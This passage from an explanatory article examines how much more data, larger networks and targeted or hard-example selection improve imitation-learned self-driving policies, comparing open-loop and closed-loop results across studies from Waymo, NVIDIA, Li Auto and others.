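A lower loss does not guarantee better driving, so the researchers also let the networks drive in simulation. They first briefly trained each network further, giving it a route and having it plan only for its own car. For the tests, they picked interesting and varied 30-second scenes. The simulated traffic combines log playback and reactive agents.

Ten times a second, the network generates 128 possible paths. The system chooses the path that is closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for progress along the route. The car follows that path until the system chooses the next one.

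The size of the bonus could distort the results, because a policy can avoid many collisions by hardly moving. The researchers therefore adjusted the bonus for each network until all of them were about equally assertive. They judged assertiveness by comparing the number of scenes in which the policy got much farther than the human driver with the number in which it fell well short.

A scene counts as a failure if the policy causes a collision, gets much farther along the route than the human driver did, or makes much less progress. As the amount of computation grew, the number of failures $\eta$ fell along a curve of the form

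$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{-b} + K$$

where $a$, $b$ and $K$ are positive constants. So scaling up plain imitation, without rewards or examples of crashes, made the policies better at handling scenes that were harder than average. This is much more encouraging than the 2019 experiment of Codevilla and colleagues, in which more data often made driving worse but the network stayed the same size.

The failure count is a poor measure of safety because it includes making too much or too little progress as well as colliding. Suppose a small network fails in 200 of 1,000 scenes and collides in 20 of them. A larger network could fail in only 120 scenes and still collide in 20. Baniodeh and colleagues do not report collisions separately or show how the policies did in the rarest scenes. The curve also can't show how much of the improvement came from data, because the networks that processed more examples were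 also larger.

According to *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, Waymo's own summary of the study, the closed-loop results suggest that more data and computation can improve real-world driving. This claim goes further than the study itself, in which all the driving was simulated. According to the study, its budgets cover too narrow a range to establish that closed-loop failures follow a power law.

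### The failures that remain

The constant $K$ is important for safety because, if the curve is right, it is the number of failures that would remain however much computation Waymo put into larger networks and more examples of the same kind. Adding a constant also improves the fit for the training loss and the open-loop errors.

Baniodeh and colleagues don't know what causes it. Human driving may be unpredictable, in which case some of the remaining failures may be harmless. For example, the human may have waited behind a stopped van while the policy safely went around it, or the other way round. The researchers think other causes are more likely, mainly the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between examples and the simple descriptions of objects that the network receives.

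The experiment can't determine whether the cause is a dataset that is too small or boxes that leave out something important. More driving data would help in the first case, but in the second, a company would do better to spend its money on richer input.

If a fleet needs new miles of driving data, it can easily get them from the other drivers it passes. In a side experiment, the researchers removed their own car's movements from the training data and trained networks only on the road users around it. These networks still predicted the car's movements reasonably well, and ten miles of observing other drivers were as useful as two to three miles of expert demonstrations. Other drivers also get into dangerous situations that a careful safety driver avoids, so observing them might be especially helpful for rare events. The experiment did not test this, because it measured only the average loss.

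### NVIDIA's camera-based policies

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA studied a policy that drives from camera images. They built ten training sets, from 16 to 8,192 hours, each containing the previous set and twice its size. The driving data come from more than ten countries, and the test roads are in different areas from the training roads. The average speed works out to about 30 miles an hour, compared with 12.5 in Waymo's data, so NVIDIA's data include much more open road.

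The policy receives one image from a front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command for any upcoming turn or lane change. It returns a single path for the next three seconds. The researchers left out the car's earlier positions to avoid the copycat problem. The main measure, which is open-loop, is the distance between the end of the predicted path and the car's actual position after three seconds.

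| Maneuver | Share of the data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 2.5% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 3.5% |
| Lane changing | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 2.5% |
| All driving | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m | 2.6% |

So the last 4,096 hours reduced the average error by 2.4 centimeters. The curve that Naumann and colleagues fitted to all ten results predicts that further gains will be smaller still. If the error with 16 hours is set to 1, the error $y$ with $x$ hours is

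$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

At 8,192 hours of training data, the curve gives an error of 0.581, which is 42% below the starting point. Only 0.038 of that error shrinks with more data. Halving that 0.038 would take 5.8 times as many hours, and removing it would lower the total error by less than 7%. The researchers estimate that a 1% improvement needs about 4,000 more hours, 3% needs 29,000 and 5% needs 273,000.

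Even these estimates may be too optimistic. The researchers fitted a curve to the results from training sets of up to 2,048 hours and used it to predict that the policy would reach an error of 0.912 meters with 4,793 hours of data, but reaching that error took 8,192 hours.

Between 16 and 8,192 hours of training data, the error fell by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turning and 30% for lane changes. Turns make up only a twentieth of the data, so these results don't show that rarity alone prevents improvement. But even the smallest training set contains nearly half an hour of lane changes, so these maneuvers are far more common than a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street.

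Part of the limit comes from the size of the network. The policy above has 18.4 million parameters. A version with 31.5 million reached the same average error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192, and for lane changes it needed only 1,815 hours. The floor of 0.543 is therefore specific to the smaller network. This agrees with Waymo's finding that networks and data should grow together.

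Adding two side cameras also helped with the harder maneuvers. With 512 hours of data, it improved predictions for turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%, more than the last doubling of the data did. The average over all driving barely changed, because most driving is lane keeping, for which the front camera is usually enough.

In closed loop, the benefit of extra data ended much sooner. Naumann and colleagues tested their policies in a realistic simulator, on two highway scenarios with very little traffic, and measured how far the car drove before it left the road. This distance increased with the amount of data up to 256 hours and then leveled off at about one kilometer, even though the fitted curve for open-loop error fell by another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours.

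A car on a highway covers a kilometer in well under a minute. The test was also easy because the policy mainly had to stay in its lane, the maneuver that makes up nearly 92% of its training data. The researchers tried larger planning networks and altered the training images to help the policy handle the simulator's appearance, but neither change helped. They think covariate shift is partly responsible and suggest adding examples of the car steering back to the middle of the lane.

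### Fixed networks and different training signals

A newer experiment shows a similar leveling off in policies that take objects as input. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained behavior cloning policies on between 100 and 80,000 nine-second scenes and tested them in closed loop. The policies collided with other vehicles in 18.3% of new scenes after training on 100 scenes, and in 7.3% after training on either 5,000 or 80,000. The share of new scenes in which the car left the road fell a little further, from 8.6% with 5,000 training scenes to 6.5% with 80,000.

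The lowest collision rate was 6.0%, with 20,000 scenes. Results varied between the three training runs at each size, especially at 40,000 scenes, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. But training on 16 times as much data didn't come close to halving the collision rate.

All of these policies had 1.4 million parameters, close to the smallest networks in Waymo's study. The leveling off is therefore consistent with Waymo's result, in which the network grew as well. It shows that a company can collect much more driving data and barely improve its policy if the rest of the system stays the same. Jeon and colleagues also trained a policy by trial and error in the simulator, and after 10,000 training scenes it collided in only 2.3% of scenes.

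The training signal may also limit how much driving improves with more data. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, point out that a network with billions of parameters learns from very little information if each example only shows where the car went next. They therefore also trained the network to predict camera images. To predict an image well, it has to represent where other cars are and how they move, even if those cars had no effect on the expert's path. The network can skip image prediction when it drives, so the extra training task does not slow it down.

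Li and colleagues trained two designs, each with and without image prediction, on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames of driving. One design converts images into discrete codes, and the other uses continuous features. They tested the models on 100 challenging scenarios. The table below gives relative changes because the published collision rates are marked as percentages but look like fractions.

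| Policy | Change in collisions, 70,000 to 700,000 frames | Change in collisions, 700,000 to 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete codes, driving only | −42% | −14% |
| Discrete codes with image prediction | −46% | −25% |
| Continuous features, driving only | −51% | −22% |
| Continuous features with image prediction | −38% | −41% |

The first increase in training data is tenfold and the second is a hundredfold. The second increase reduced collisions by 14% and 22% for the versions trained only on driving. If they had kept improving at their initial rate, the reductions would have been 67% and 76%.

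With the largest dataset, 70 million frames, adding image prediction lowered collisions by 20% in the design with discrete codes and by 16% in the continuous design. With 700,000 frames, it raised collisions by 11% in the continuous design. Li and colleagues say that policies trained only on driving quickly stop improving as the data grow. That fits the discrete design, whose average path error fell by just 4% over the last hundredfold increase in data. The continuous design's error fell by 22%, so it was still improving.

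They also found a case in which extra data made driving worse. Some policies were trained first on nuPlan, a large general dataset, and then on a smaller one with more difficult maneuvers. Two of the policies that were trained only to drive handled the difficult maneuvers worse after this first stage, apparently because they had fitted too closely to the ordinary driving in nuPlan. Policies that also predicted images benefited from the first stage.

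### Do open-loop gains carry over to closed-loop driving?

Most data on scaling come from open-loop tests, because these are easy to run and need no simulator. Before Waymo's study, the usual view was that open-loop and closed-loop results often differ. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dauner and colleagues and several others for this view.

They argue that those studies compared policies with different designs, sizes and training objectives, any of which could improve one score and not the other. In their own experiment, only the scale changed, and the open-loop and closed-loop scores improved together. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

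Li and colleagues' results fit this argument well. Within each design, every increase in data reduced both path errors and collisions. But a design with a smaller path error than another could still have more collisions. With 70 million frames, a 7-billion-parameter version of TransFuser, an older driving network, had a slightly smaller path error than a 50-million-parameter version but 14% more collisions. Other traffic doesn't react in the benchmark used to measure collisions, so the collision results are only partial evidence about closed-loop driving.

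NVIDIA's experiment is harder to reconcile with Waymo's conclusion. Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while they increased the data, yet their open-loop and closed-loop results diverged after 256 hours. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise found a power law in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones. So differences between designs can't fully explain why open-loop and closed-loop results diverge.

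Waymo's failure measure probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Two of its three conditions depend on whether the policy made about as much progress as the human driver, so they test imitation. A network that predicts human driving better would be expected to match human progress better too. NVIDIA's measure, the distance driven before the car leaves the road, does not compare the policy with a human driver.

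The simulators also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. A simulated box looks much like a recorded one, so Waymo's policies received familiar input. NVIDIA's policies learned from real photographs but had to drive using computer-generated images. The altered training images may not have closed this gap completely.

How much a policy gains from more data also depends on how it chooses its path. Waymo's policies generate 128 paths and follow one near the center of the group, while NVIDIA's return a single path. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared these two approaches in closed loop, using a planner that returns a single path and a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a path and so can produce different reasonable paths for the same scene. Both completed more drives successfully each time the training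 set doubled. The single-path planner was slightly better with little data, but its progress slowed after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest set and ended up well ahead.

The stopped van example suggests a reason. If a policy has to average waiting and passing, more recordings of both don't improve the average, but a policy that can represent both choices can use them to learn each more precisely.

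Changing the type of training data, while keeping the same design, can also improve open-loop results without improving closed-loop driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained an existing planner, DiffusionDrive, on additional scenes in which another car behaves aggressively. The planner then had the lowest path error and collision rate of all the methods in an open-loop test on aggressive traffic. In closed loop, it collided in 38.8% of scenes, compared with 37.5% before the extra training.

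An engineer who is only making a tested design larger can probably use open-loop error as a guide between closed-loop tests. Open-loop error is much less reliable when the design or the type of data changes.

### What the scaling curves leave out

None of these curves shows how quickly a policy improves in a particular kind of rare, dangerous situation. Waymo's study combines the results from its interesting and varied test scenes into one number. Naumann and colleagues explicitly leave out unusual cases, because finding them would require definitions, labels and separate detection methods. Li and colleagues come closest with their 100 scenarios, but their training data also contained an unusually large share of challenging events, so a fleet that recorded more ordinary driving would not get the same result.

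Jeon and colleagues investigated why policies still crash after training on a lot of data. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a particular piece of information from a network's internal numbers. The probes predicted which square of a grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, with each square 12.5 meters wide. If a probe predicts this better from the network's internal numbers than from its raw input, the network has computed something about where the vehicle is going.

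More training data helped the network concentrate on vehicles that would soon be close. Even when trained on 80,000 scenes, it didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. In scenes that ended in a collision, the signal near the car was weak and scattered four, three and two seconds beforehand. It became concentrated around the colliding vehicle only in the last second, which the researchers consider too late to avoid a crash.

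This analysis covers only collisions, so it can't show how often the policy detects a vehicle early enough to avoid it. It does suggest what goes wrong when the policy fails, and that the same problem remains after a large increase in data.

The researchers then changed the network's internal numbers. In some scenes they corrected a wrong prediction about another vehicle, and in others they made the vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path. The policy's planned path, as decoded by another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases, often to a safer one. The policy could often respond to a threat once the network represented it, so late or wrong predictions are probably an important part of the problem. However, the researchers did not measure whether these changes in the decoded plan prevented collisions in the simulator.

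The policies also showed signs of relying on the misleading cues that make some extra data useless. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from a scene, which should make driving easier, the policies left the road more often. They had apparently learned to use the surrounding traffic to tell where the road goes. This effect weakened with more data but did not disappear.

Recent large models also perform badly in rare scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026), a project that generates artificial examples of unusual driving, tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models in closed loop at complex intersections, near cyclists and unusual vehicles, and in work zones. The average collision rate was 58.8% for Alpamayo R1 and 61.1% for Alpamayo 1.5. Rates of exactly 50% and 100% in some categories suggest that the test had very few scenes, so the difference between the models means little, but both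 averages are far too high for a car on a public road.

A single scaling curve for all driving is also a poor guide to what a company should record next, because it counts an hour of highway driving the same as an hour of driving through work zones. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) fit a separate scaling law for each kind of driving and add data from whichever kind they predict will bring the largest gain. Their method outperformed other selection methods with up to 80% less data.

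## Does it matter more which driving is added than how much?

Dimlioglu and colleagues sort recorded driving by type to make it more useful. A company can also sort it by difficulty, and most recorded driving is very easy. Waymo researchers found that about half of a random sample of their fleet's recordings showed no other road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested how well a policy drives after learning from only a tenth of the recordings, and whether it matters which tenth.

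### How Waymo scored segments for difficulty

Nobody had labeled the segments as easy or hard, so Bronstein and colleagues used results from Waymo's routine software tests to find the hard ones. Waymo regularly tests new versions of its planning software on recorded segments, and people review the simulated collisions and near misses. A segment that causes trouble for several different planners is probably hard for a new policy too. Letting the policy drive every segment to see where it fails would have meant simulating hundreds of thousands of miles repeatedly, because the policy changes throughout training.

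The researchers first turned each segment into a list of numbers. They drew two pictures of the segment from above, one showing the path of Waymo's own car and the other showing the road layout and everyone else's paths. A network learned to tell whether a pair of these pictures, one of each kind, came from the same segment. To do this well, it has to capture how a car's path fits its surroundings. For example, a path that slows and bends to the left probably belongs with a picture that shows something blocking the lane.

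A second, smaller network takes these numbers and predicts whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss in the segment. It learned from 5,600 simulations in which this happened and 80,000 in which it didn't. The researchers had discarded nearly all the uneventful simulations, so the real proportion of collisions and near misses is far lower, and a difficulty score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of one. The scores can only rank segments, so the researchers sorted the training segments by score and divided them into ten buckets of equal size. The average score is 0.013 in the easiest bucket and 0.573 in the hardest.

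The ranking also predicted difficulty well for policies quite unlike the planners used to produce it. These policies collided, left the road, and missed their route more often in the higher buckets, although the score was meant to predict only collisions and near misses. In a separate experiment, training ignored the scores and favored whichever buckets currently gave the policy the highest loss. It ended up favoring the buckets in order of difficulty.

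### Training on a chosen tenth

The full training set contained more than 5 million ten-second segments, or about 14,000 hours of driving. Bronstein and colleagues trained policies on all of it, on a random tenth, on the easiest bucket and on the hardest bucket. They also tried two milder schemes that drew a tenth of the data from across all ten buckets.

In one of these, each bucket's share depends on the range of scores it covers. The hardest bucket covers more than half of the whole range, so it supplies about 57% of the training examples, and the easiest supplies about 2%. The other scheme starts with equal shares and shifts gradually toward hard segments. At training step $t$, bucket $k$ has the weight

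$$q_k(t) = (1-\bar d_k)\,\alpha^{t} + \bar d_k, \qquad \alpha = 0.999975$$

where $\bar d_k$ is the bucket's average difficulty score. Dividing each weight by the sum of all ten gives the bucket's share. At the start every weight is 1, so each bucket supplies 10% of the examples. As $\alpha^t$ shrinks, the weights approach the average scores. By step 200,000, when training stops, the hardest bucket supplies about 35% and the easiest about 1%.

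The researchers trained ten policies for each scheme, using different random seeds, and tested them in closed loop with log playback on 20,000 randomly chosen segments. In the table, a failure is a collision or leaving the road or the route, and progress is the distance travelled along the route relative to the expert's.

| Training data | Collisions | Left the road | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
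| All segments | 1.46% | 0.73% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 0.67% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 0.98% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 0.74% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Shares by score range | 1.17% | 0.75% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift to hard segments | 1.25% | 0.74% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Which driving was used for training mattered more than how much. Training on ten times as much ordinary driving made no measurable difference, while policies trained on the easiest tenth of the data collided almost three times as often as those trained on a random tenth. Favoring hard segments cut collisions by 14 to 20% compared with training on the full dataset.

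The gain is modest. For the two milder schemes, the difference in collisions from the full record is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The differences in overall failures are less certain. A collision rate of 1.17% in ten-second segments amounts to one collision every 14 minutes, compared with one every 11 minutes for the full record. Log playback causes some of these collisions, but a policy like this would still be far from ready for public streets.

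The researchers also ran a test with reactive agents, using segments in which these agents could control at least eight other vehicles. The policy with shares by score range collided in 1.16% of segments and the random-tenth policy in 1.47%, so the advantage doesn't depend on log playback. However, the policy with shares by score range covered 75.5% of the expert's distance and the random-tenth policy 84.6%, so some of its safety in this test may come from driving more timidly. That explanation is less likely in the main test, where the two policies made almost the same progress.

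### The cost of hard examples

Training a policy mostly on hard segments can make it worse at easy ones. In the easier buckets, the policies trained most heavily on hard segments did no better than the random-tenth policy, and sometimes did worse. They were especially poor at staying on the road and following the route, because ordinary driving had become too rare in their training data.

Most road segments are easy, so a small rise in collisions there can outweigh a larger improvement on hard segments. Suppose a policy collides in 10% of the hardest 1% of segments, and extra training on those segments reduces this to 8%. The overall collision rate falls by 0.02 percentage points. If the rate in the other 99% rises by 0.03 points, the policy collides more often overall.

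The gradual shift mostly avoided this problem. It reduced collisions in the hardest segments less than the stronger schemes did, but it also did well in the easy segments and had the fewest failures of the schemes in the table. Training on the hardest and easiest tenths together worked about as well, with 1.28% collisions and 2.94% failures, although it used twice as much data. The easiest tenth was the worst training set by itself, but it complemented the hardest tenth. Training on only the hardest 1% was too selective, and the policy failed in 3.66% of segments, more often than with the full record.

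Showing hard segments more often has two effects, which are easy to confuse. The policy gets more practice on them, and they also count for more in the average that training tries to improve. The runs in which training chose buckets by loss help to separate the two. In some of them, Bronstein and colleagues multiplied each example's loss by

$$w_k = \left(\frac{1}{10\,q_k}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $q_k$ is now the bucket's share of the training examples and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. If a bucket supplies 50% of the examples instead of its natural 10%, full correction ($\beta = 1$) gives each of them a weight of 0.2. The policy still practices on hard segments five times as often, but they count no more in total than they would in a random sample.

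With the stronger preference for high-loss buckets, the collision rate was 1.06% without correction, 1.47% with half correction ($\beta = 0.5$) and 1.99% with full correction. So the benefit seems to come mainly from giving hard segments more weight. Behavior cloning normally weights every recorded moment equally, which appears to be part of the problem.

The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive. Full correction puts very large weights on the few easy examples that remain, which makes training noisy and may explain why it did worse than training on a random tenth of the data. A related method reached 1.16% in one setting despite full correction. The researchers also tried 15 settings of these adaptive methods, so the best and worst results are probably partly due to chance.

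### Did the fixed training budget hide a benefit?

Bronstein and colleagues write that adding more data can't make a policy robust in safety-critical situations. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they trained every policy for the same 200,000 steps.

Neither this paper nor the San Francisco study, which introduced the policy, states how many segments the policy processed at each training step. If it was 32, the policy processed 6.4 million segments in total, which is little more than one pass through the full record but about 13 passes through a tenth of it. If it was 256, the policy made about 10 passes through the full record or 102 through a tenth. Either way, the policy trained on the full record processed no more examples than the others, but it repeated each one less often.

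This is why the result doesn't contradict Waymo's later scaling laws. Baniodeh and colleagues' policies improved as the networks grew and processed more examples from a fixed dataset. The 2022 experiment held the network size and the number of examples constant and varied only how many of the examples were new. Repeated segments were almost as useful as new ones. The network in the San Francisco study was fairly small, with an internal bottleneck of size 128, and the extra data might have helped a larger network that trained for longer.

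From step 100,000 onward, the researchers checked each policy every 10,000 steps on separate validation segments and kept the best version. This guards against training a policy for too long on little data, but it doesn't help a policy that would have kept improving after training ended at step 200,000.

Random variation could also have hidden a benefit. The two collision rates, 1.46% and 1.50%, each have a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the effect of using all the data runs from 19% fewer collisions to 14% more. If collisions followed a power law with an exponent of 0.09, ten times the data would reduce them by 19%, which the experiment could easily have missed. An exponent of 0.5 would have reduced them by 68%, a change large enough for the experiment to detect.

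The average could also hide a very important safety improvement in the most dangerous segments. If the policy collided in 10% of the hardest 1% of segments, and training on the full record halved that rate, the overall collision rate would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the standard error.

Finally, these policies combined behavior cloning with model-based generative adversarial imitation learning (MGAIL), which trains a policy partly on the results of its own simulated driving. Such a policy may drive a segment differently each time it returns to it, so it can learn something new from an old recording, whereas pure behavior cloning repeats exactly the same states and actions. A policy may therefore learn more from a tenth of the record with MGAIL than with behavior cloning alone, and Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other method.

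Training budgets are always limited, and within a limited budget the choice of data can matter more than having ten times as much. Finding out whether extra ordinary driving is useless requires a different experiment, in which each policy trains until it stops improving.

### A few thousand more examples of one maneuver

Yupeng Zheng and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they collected ONE-Drive, a dataset of about 4 million demonstrations and 30,000 hours of real driving. Their policy takes images from seven cameras and measurements from a laser scanner, and plans the next six seconds. Training took 600,000 steps with 10,000 demonstrations and 31 million steps, about 50 times as many, with 4 million.

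The open-loop error fell steadily. If $X$ is the number of demonstrations and $Y$ the average distance from the expert's path, scaled to a common standard, the fitted curve is

$$Y = 0.683\,X^{-0.188}$$

Doubling the data reduces the error by 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. So more ordinary driving helped, though slowly, when training was long enough to use it.

In closed-loop tests, the policies drove in 100 reconstructed scenes and received separate scores for safety, comfort, traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation kept improving as the data grew. Safety rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that once a policy follows the expert's path fairly closely, small further corrections rarely affect safety. They point out that their open-loop and closed-loop scenes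 don't fully match, so comparisons between the two are rough.

The researchers then tested whether adding specific kinds of driving helps. They divided the demonstrations into 23 types and picked two that the policy handled badly. Judging by their labels, one involves changing lanes to take a side road and the other involves joining a main road or highway from a side road. The researchers increased the number of demonstrations of these two types while keeping the training set at 2 million.

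| Maneuver | Demonstrations of it | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

With about four times as many demonstrations, the error fell by 33% for the lane change and by 25% for joining a main road. These gains correspond to power-law exponents of about 0.27 and 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.188 for the dataset as a whole. Adding demonstrations of a rare maneuver is therefore efficient mainly because it takes so few to quadruple the number.

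For the lane change, the researchers added fewer than 17,000 demonstrations, less than 1% of the training set. If the error for this maneuver followed the overall curve, cutting it by 33% through ordinary dataset growth would require a dataset 8.3 times as large, or almost 15 million more demonstrations. A company that knows which maneuver its policy does badly can therefore collect much less driving data by targeting that maneuver.

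This is good evidence about uncommon maneuvers, but neither maneuver is an emergency, and the errors were measured in open-loop tests. The table also omits the other 21 types, some of which must have lost demonstrations to make room. They would have lost very few, though, so a large drop in performance on them is unlikely.

### Collecting corrections

Selecting from recorded driving only works if the recordings contain the right driving, and even the hardest segments contain few recoveries. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a way to collect more of them, called dataset aggregation (DAgger), in the paper with the error bounds described earlier.

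DAgger begins with an ordinary cloned policy and lets it drive. The expert then labels each state the policy reached with the action it would have taken. These pairs of states and actions go into the dataset, the policy trains again on all of it, and the process repeats. Suppose the first policy drifts to the right until it is half a meter from the parked cars. The original recordings of good driving don't include that state, but after the first round the dataset shows the expert steering left from it.

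Training the policy on states it reaches itself directly addresses covariate shift. It helps less when a single mistake causes a crash, because the policy then has no chance to recover.

The main difficulty is getting the expert's corrections. On a real road, someone would have to let a partly trained policy drive and make mistakes, and a human would have to give the correct steering angle while their steering has no effect on the car. Both are much easier in a simulator with an automated expert, but then the policy can only become as good as that expert.

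Recorded driving can sometimes replace new labels from an expert. In *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du, Acerbo and colleagues (2022) let their policy drive the first few steps of a recorded segment, so that it drifts off course, and then train it to move back toward the human's path over the remaining steps. This method assumes that the human's path is still a sensible target from wherever the car has ended up.

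ChauffeurNet, which Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described in 2018, creates corrections without letting the policy drive. It alters recordings by moving the car away from its real path, and the policy learns to return. Some of these altered examples lead to a simulated collision or take the car off the road. Copying them would teach the policy to crash, so training penalizes those outcomes instead. The drawback of such methods, as Du and colleagues note, is that engineers have to rely on experience to decide beforehand which disturbances to add.

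DAgger chooses which states the expert labels, but usually takes the surrounding traffic as given. Shah, DeCastro and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning*, also chose the traffic. In the CARLA simulator, their car crosses a junction while another vehicle rushes through and ignores the rules. They classified each drive by whether the car collided, whether it stopped, and whether it braked hard, which gives eight possible outcomes. Their method searches for traffic that produces all eight, then collects more demonstrations where the policy's and the expert's outcomes tend to differ.

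Each method started with 200 demonstrations and added 100 in each of two rounds, so the methods differed only in which demonstrations they added. The expert was a network trained on two hours of human driving. Over 500 test drives, the policy from the guided search had the same outcome as the expert in about 76%, compared with about 61% for a policy whose extra demonstrations came from random traffic. The two policies were equally good in the most common outcome, with no collision, stop or hard braking, but differed in rare ones. When the expert braked hard without stopping and avoided a collision, the guided policy matched it in 50% of cases and the other in none.

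Searching for any departure from ordinary driving, without also seeking variety, worked less well. The search kept finding the same outcome, in which the car stops and brakes hard without colliding, and 53% of the resulting training data showed it. The policy trained on this data became very good at that outcome but never matched the expert in three of the rare ones. A company that collects whatever its failure detector finds most easily could have the same problem.

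Shah and colleagues aimed to copy their expert faithfully, not to produce a safe driver. The expert collided in 174 of the 500 test drives, and a good copy should collide in the same places. The experiment shows that carefully chosen demonstrations can teach a policy rare behavior, but whether this makes the policy safer depends on the expert.

### Artificial danger and borrowed footage

Du and colleagues also created dangerous traffic artificially. They started from recorded scenes and replaced the nearby drivers with a mathematical model of how much risk a driver accepts. Each driver can be cautious or aggressive, so five nearby vehicles give 32 combinations. A search picks the combination that brings the vehicles closest together and causes the most accidents. The vehicles keep to their recorded paths and change only their speed, so the scenes are fairly realistic but include no sudden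 swerves.

In 1,250 such scenes, each four seconds long, the policy had eight collisions. In seven of them, it was hit from behind because it drove too passively. The researchers used the same risk model to alter their training data so that the car speeds up when another vehicle approaches from the rear. After two hours of retraining, the policy had five collisions, all from behind.

A fall from eight collisions to five could easily be chance, but the change in driving style was much clearer. Counts of aggressive driving, which the researchers define by how much risk a driver would perceive, rose from 60 to 111 in the dangerous scenes and from 56 to 100 in ordinary recorded traffic. Du and colleagues present this as a style they can adjust, and collisions in ordinary traffic stayed at one. But the result also shows that a remedy for one kind of accident can change driving in other situations,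 and four-second tests may be too short to reveal the consequences.

Dashboard cameras have recorded plenty of real rare events, so training on them doesn't require artificial traffic. But a modern policy needs several camera views, and a dashboard camera provides only one. *OpenLongTail* estimates the car's path from a front-camera video, then uses a video model to generate the missing side and rear views.

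The researchers trained NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 further on this material and tested it in closed loop on rare events. The driving score in the table is the average over all the events, and higher is better.

| Further training | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random trajectories and NVIDIA's rare events, real views | 0.764 | 0% |
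| Random trajectories and NVIDIA's rare events, generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events from Waymo, generated views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated views were almost as useful as real ones, which could make a very large supply of footage available for training. But random trajectories alone produced most of the improvement, reducing the collision rate from 58.8% to 11.1%. *OpenLongTail* compares its result with the original model, which overstates the importance of the rare data. The better comparison is with the model trained on random trajectories. Relative to that model, the rare data raised the score from 0.716 to 0.748 and reduced the collision rate from 11.1% to zero.

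Even that smaller gain is uncertain. The collision rate at complex intersections was 25% with random trajectories, 0% after adding NVIDIA's rare events and 12.5% after adding Waymo's. A rate of 12.5% could mean one collision in eight scenes.

### Do the gains reach hazards that nobody added?

The Waymo footage in *OpenLongTail* came from the same benchmark of rare events that Xu and colleagues built. Adding it raised the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. *OpenLongTail* attributes the drop to Waymo's footage having too few scenes in which people direct traffic or cones mark the lanes, both of which are common in NVIDIA's set. Adding more rare driving didn't help with every rare situation, and it may have weakened a skill the policy had just learned.

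Enlarging the whole dataset doesn't help all kinds of driving equally either. When Jeon and colleagues trained behavior cloning policies on more scenes, the networks' internal predictions about other vehicles improved most for vehicles driving straight and much less for those turning or reversing.

The best evidence that skills do carry over comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who left two of their 23 types of situation out of training: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. After training on 50,000 demonstrations of the other types, the policy had a clearly larger path error in the missing situations than in similar ones it had practiced. With 2 million demonstrations, most of that gap disappeared, and the error for the highway obstacle was lower than in some situations from the training data.

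Zheng and colleagues think the policy combined skills it had learned separately. Its training data included fast driving and cars steering around obstacles at low speed. A large and varied dataset allows such combinations without anyone having to predict them, an advantage that a narrow search for known hazards could miss.

However, the test was open-loop, and both situations have familiar parts. A car coming the wrong way down a one-way street may require a response that hardly any ordinary demonstration contains, such as stopping and reversing out of its path, and a policy can't assemble that response from skills it has never seen.

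## How does model-based adversarial imitation learning work?

Even with better-chosen demonstrations, behavior cloning scores each action separately, in a state that the expert reached. Adversarial imitation lets the policy drive a simulated car during training and compares the states the policy reaches with the expert's. The policy practices in situations caused by its own mistakes, without anyone having to label the right actions.

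### The policy and the discriminator

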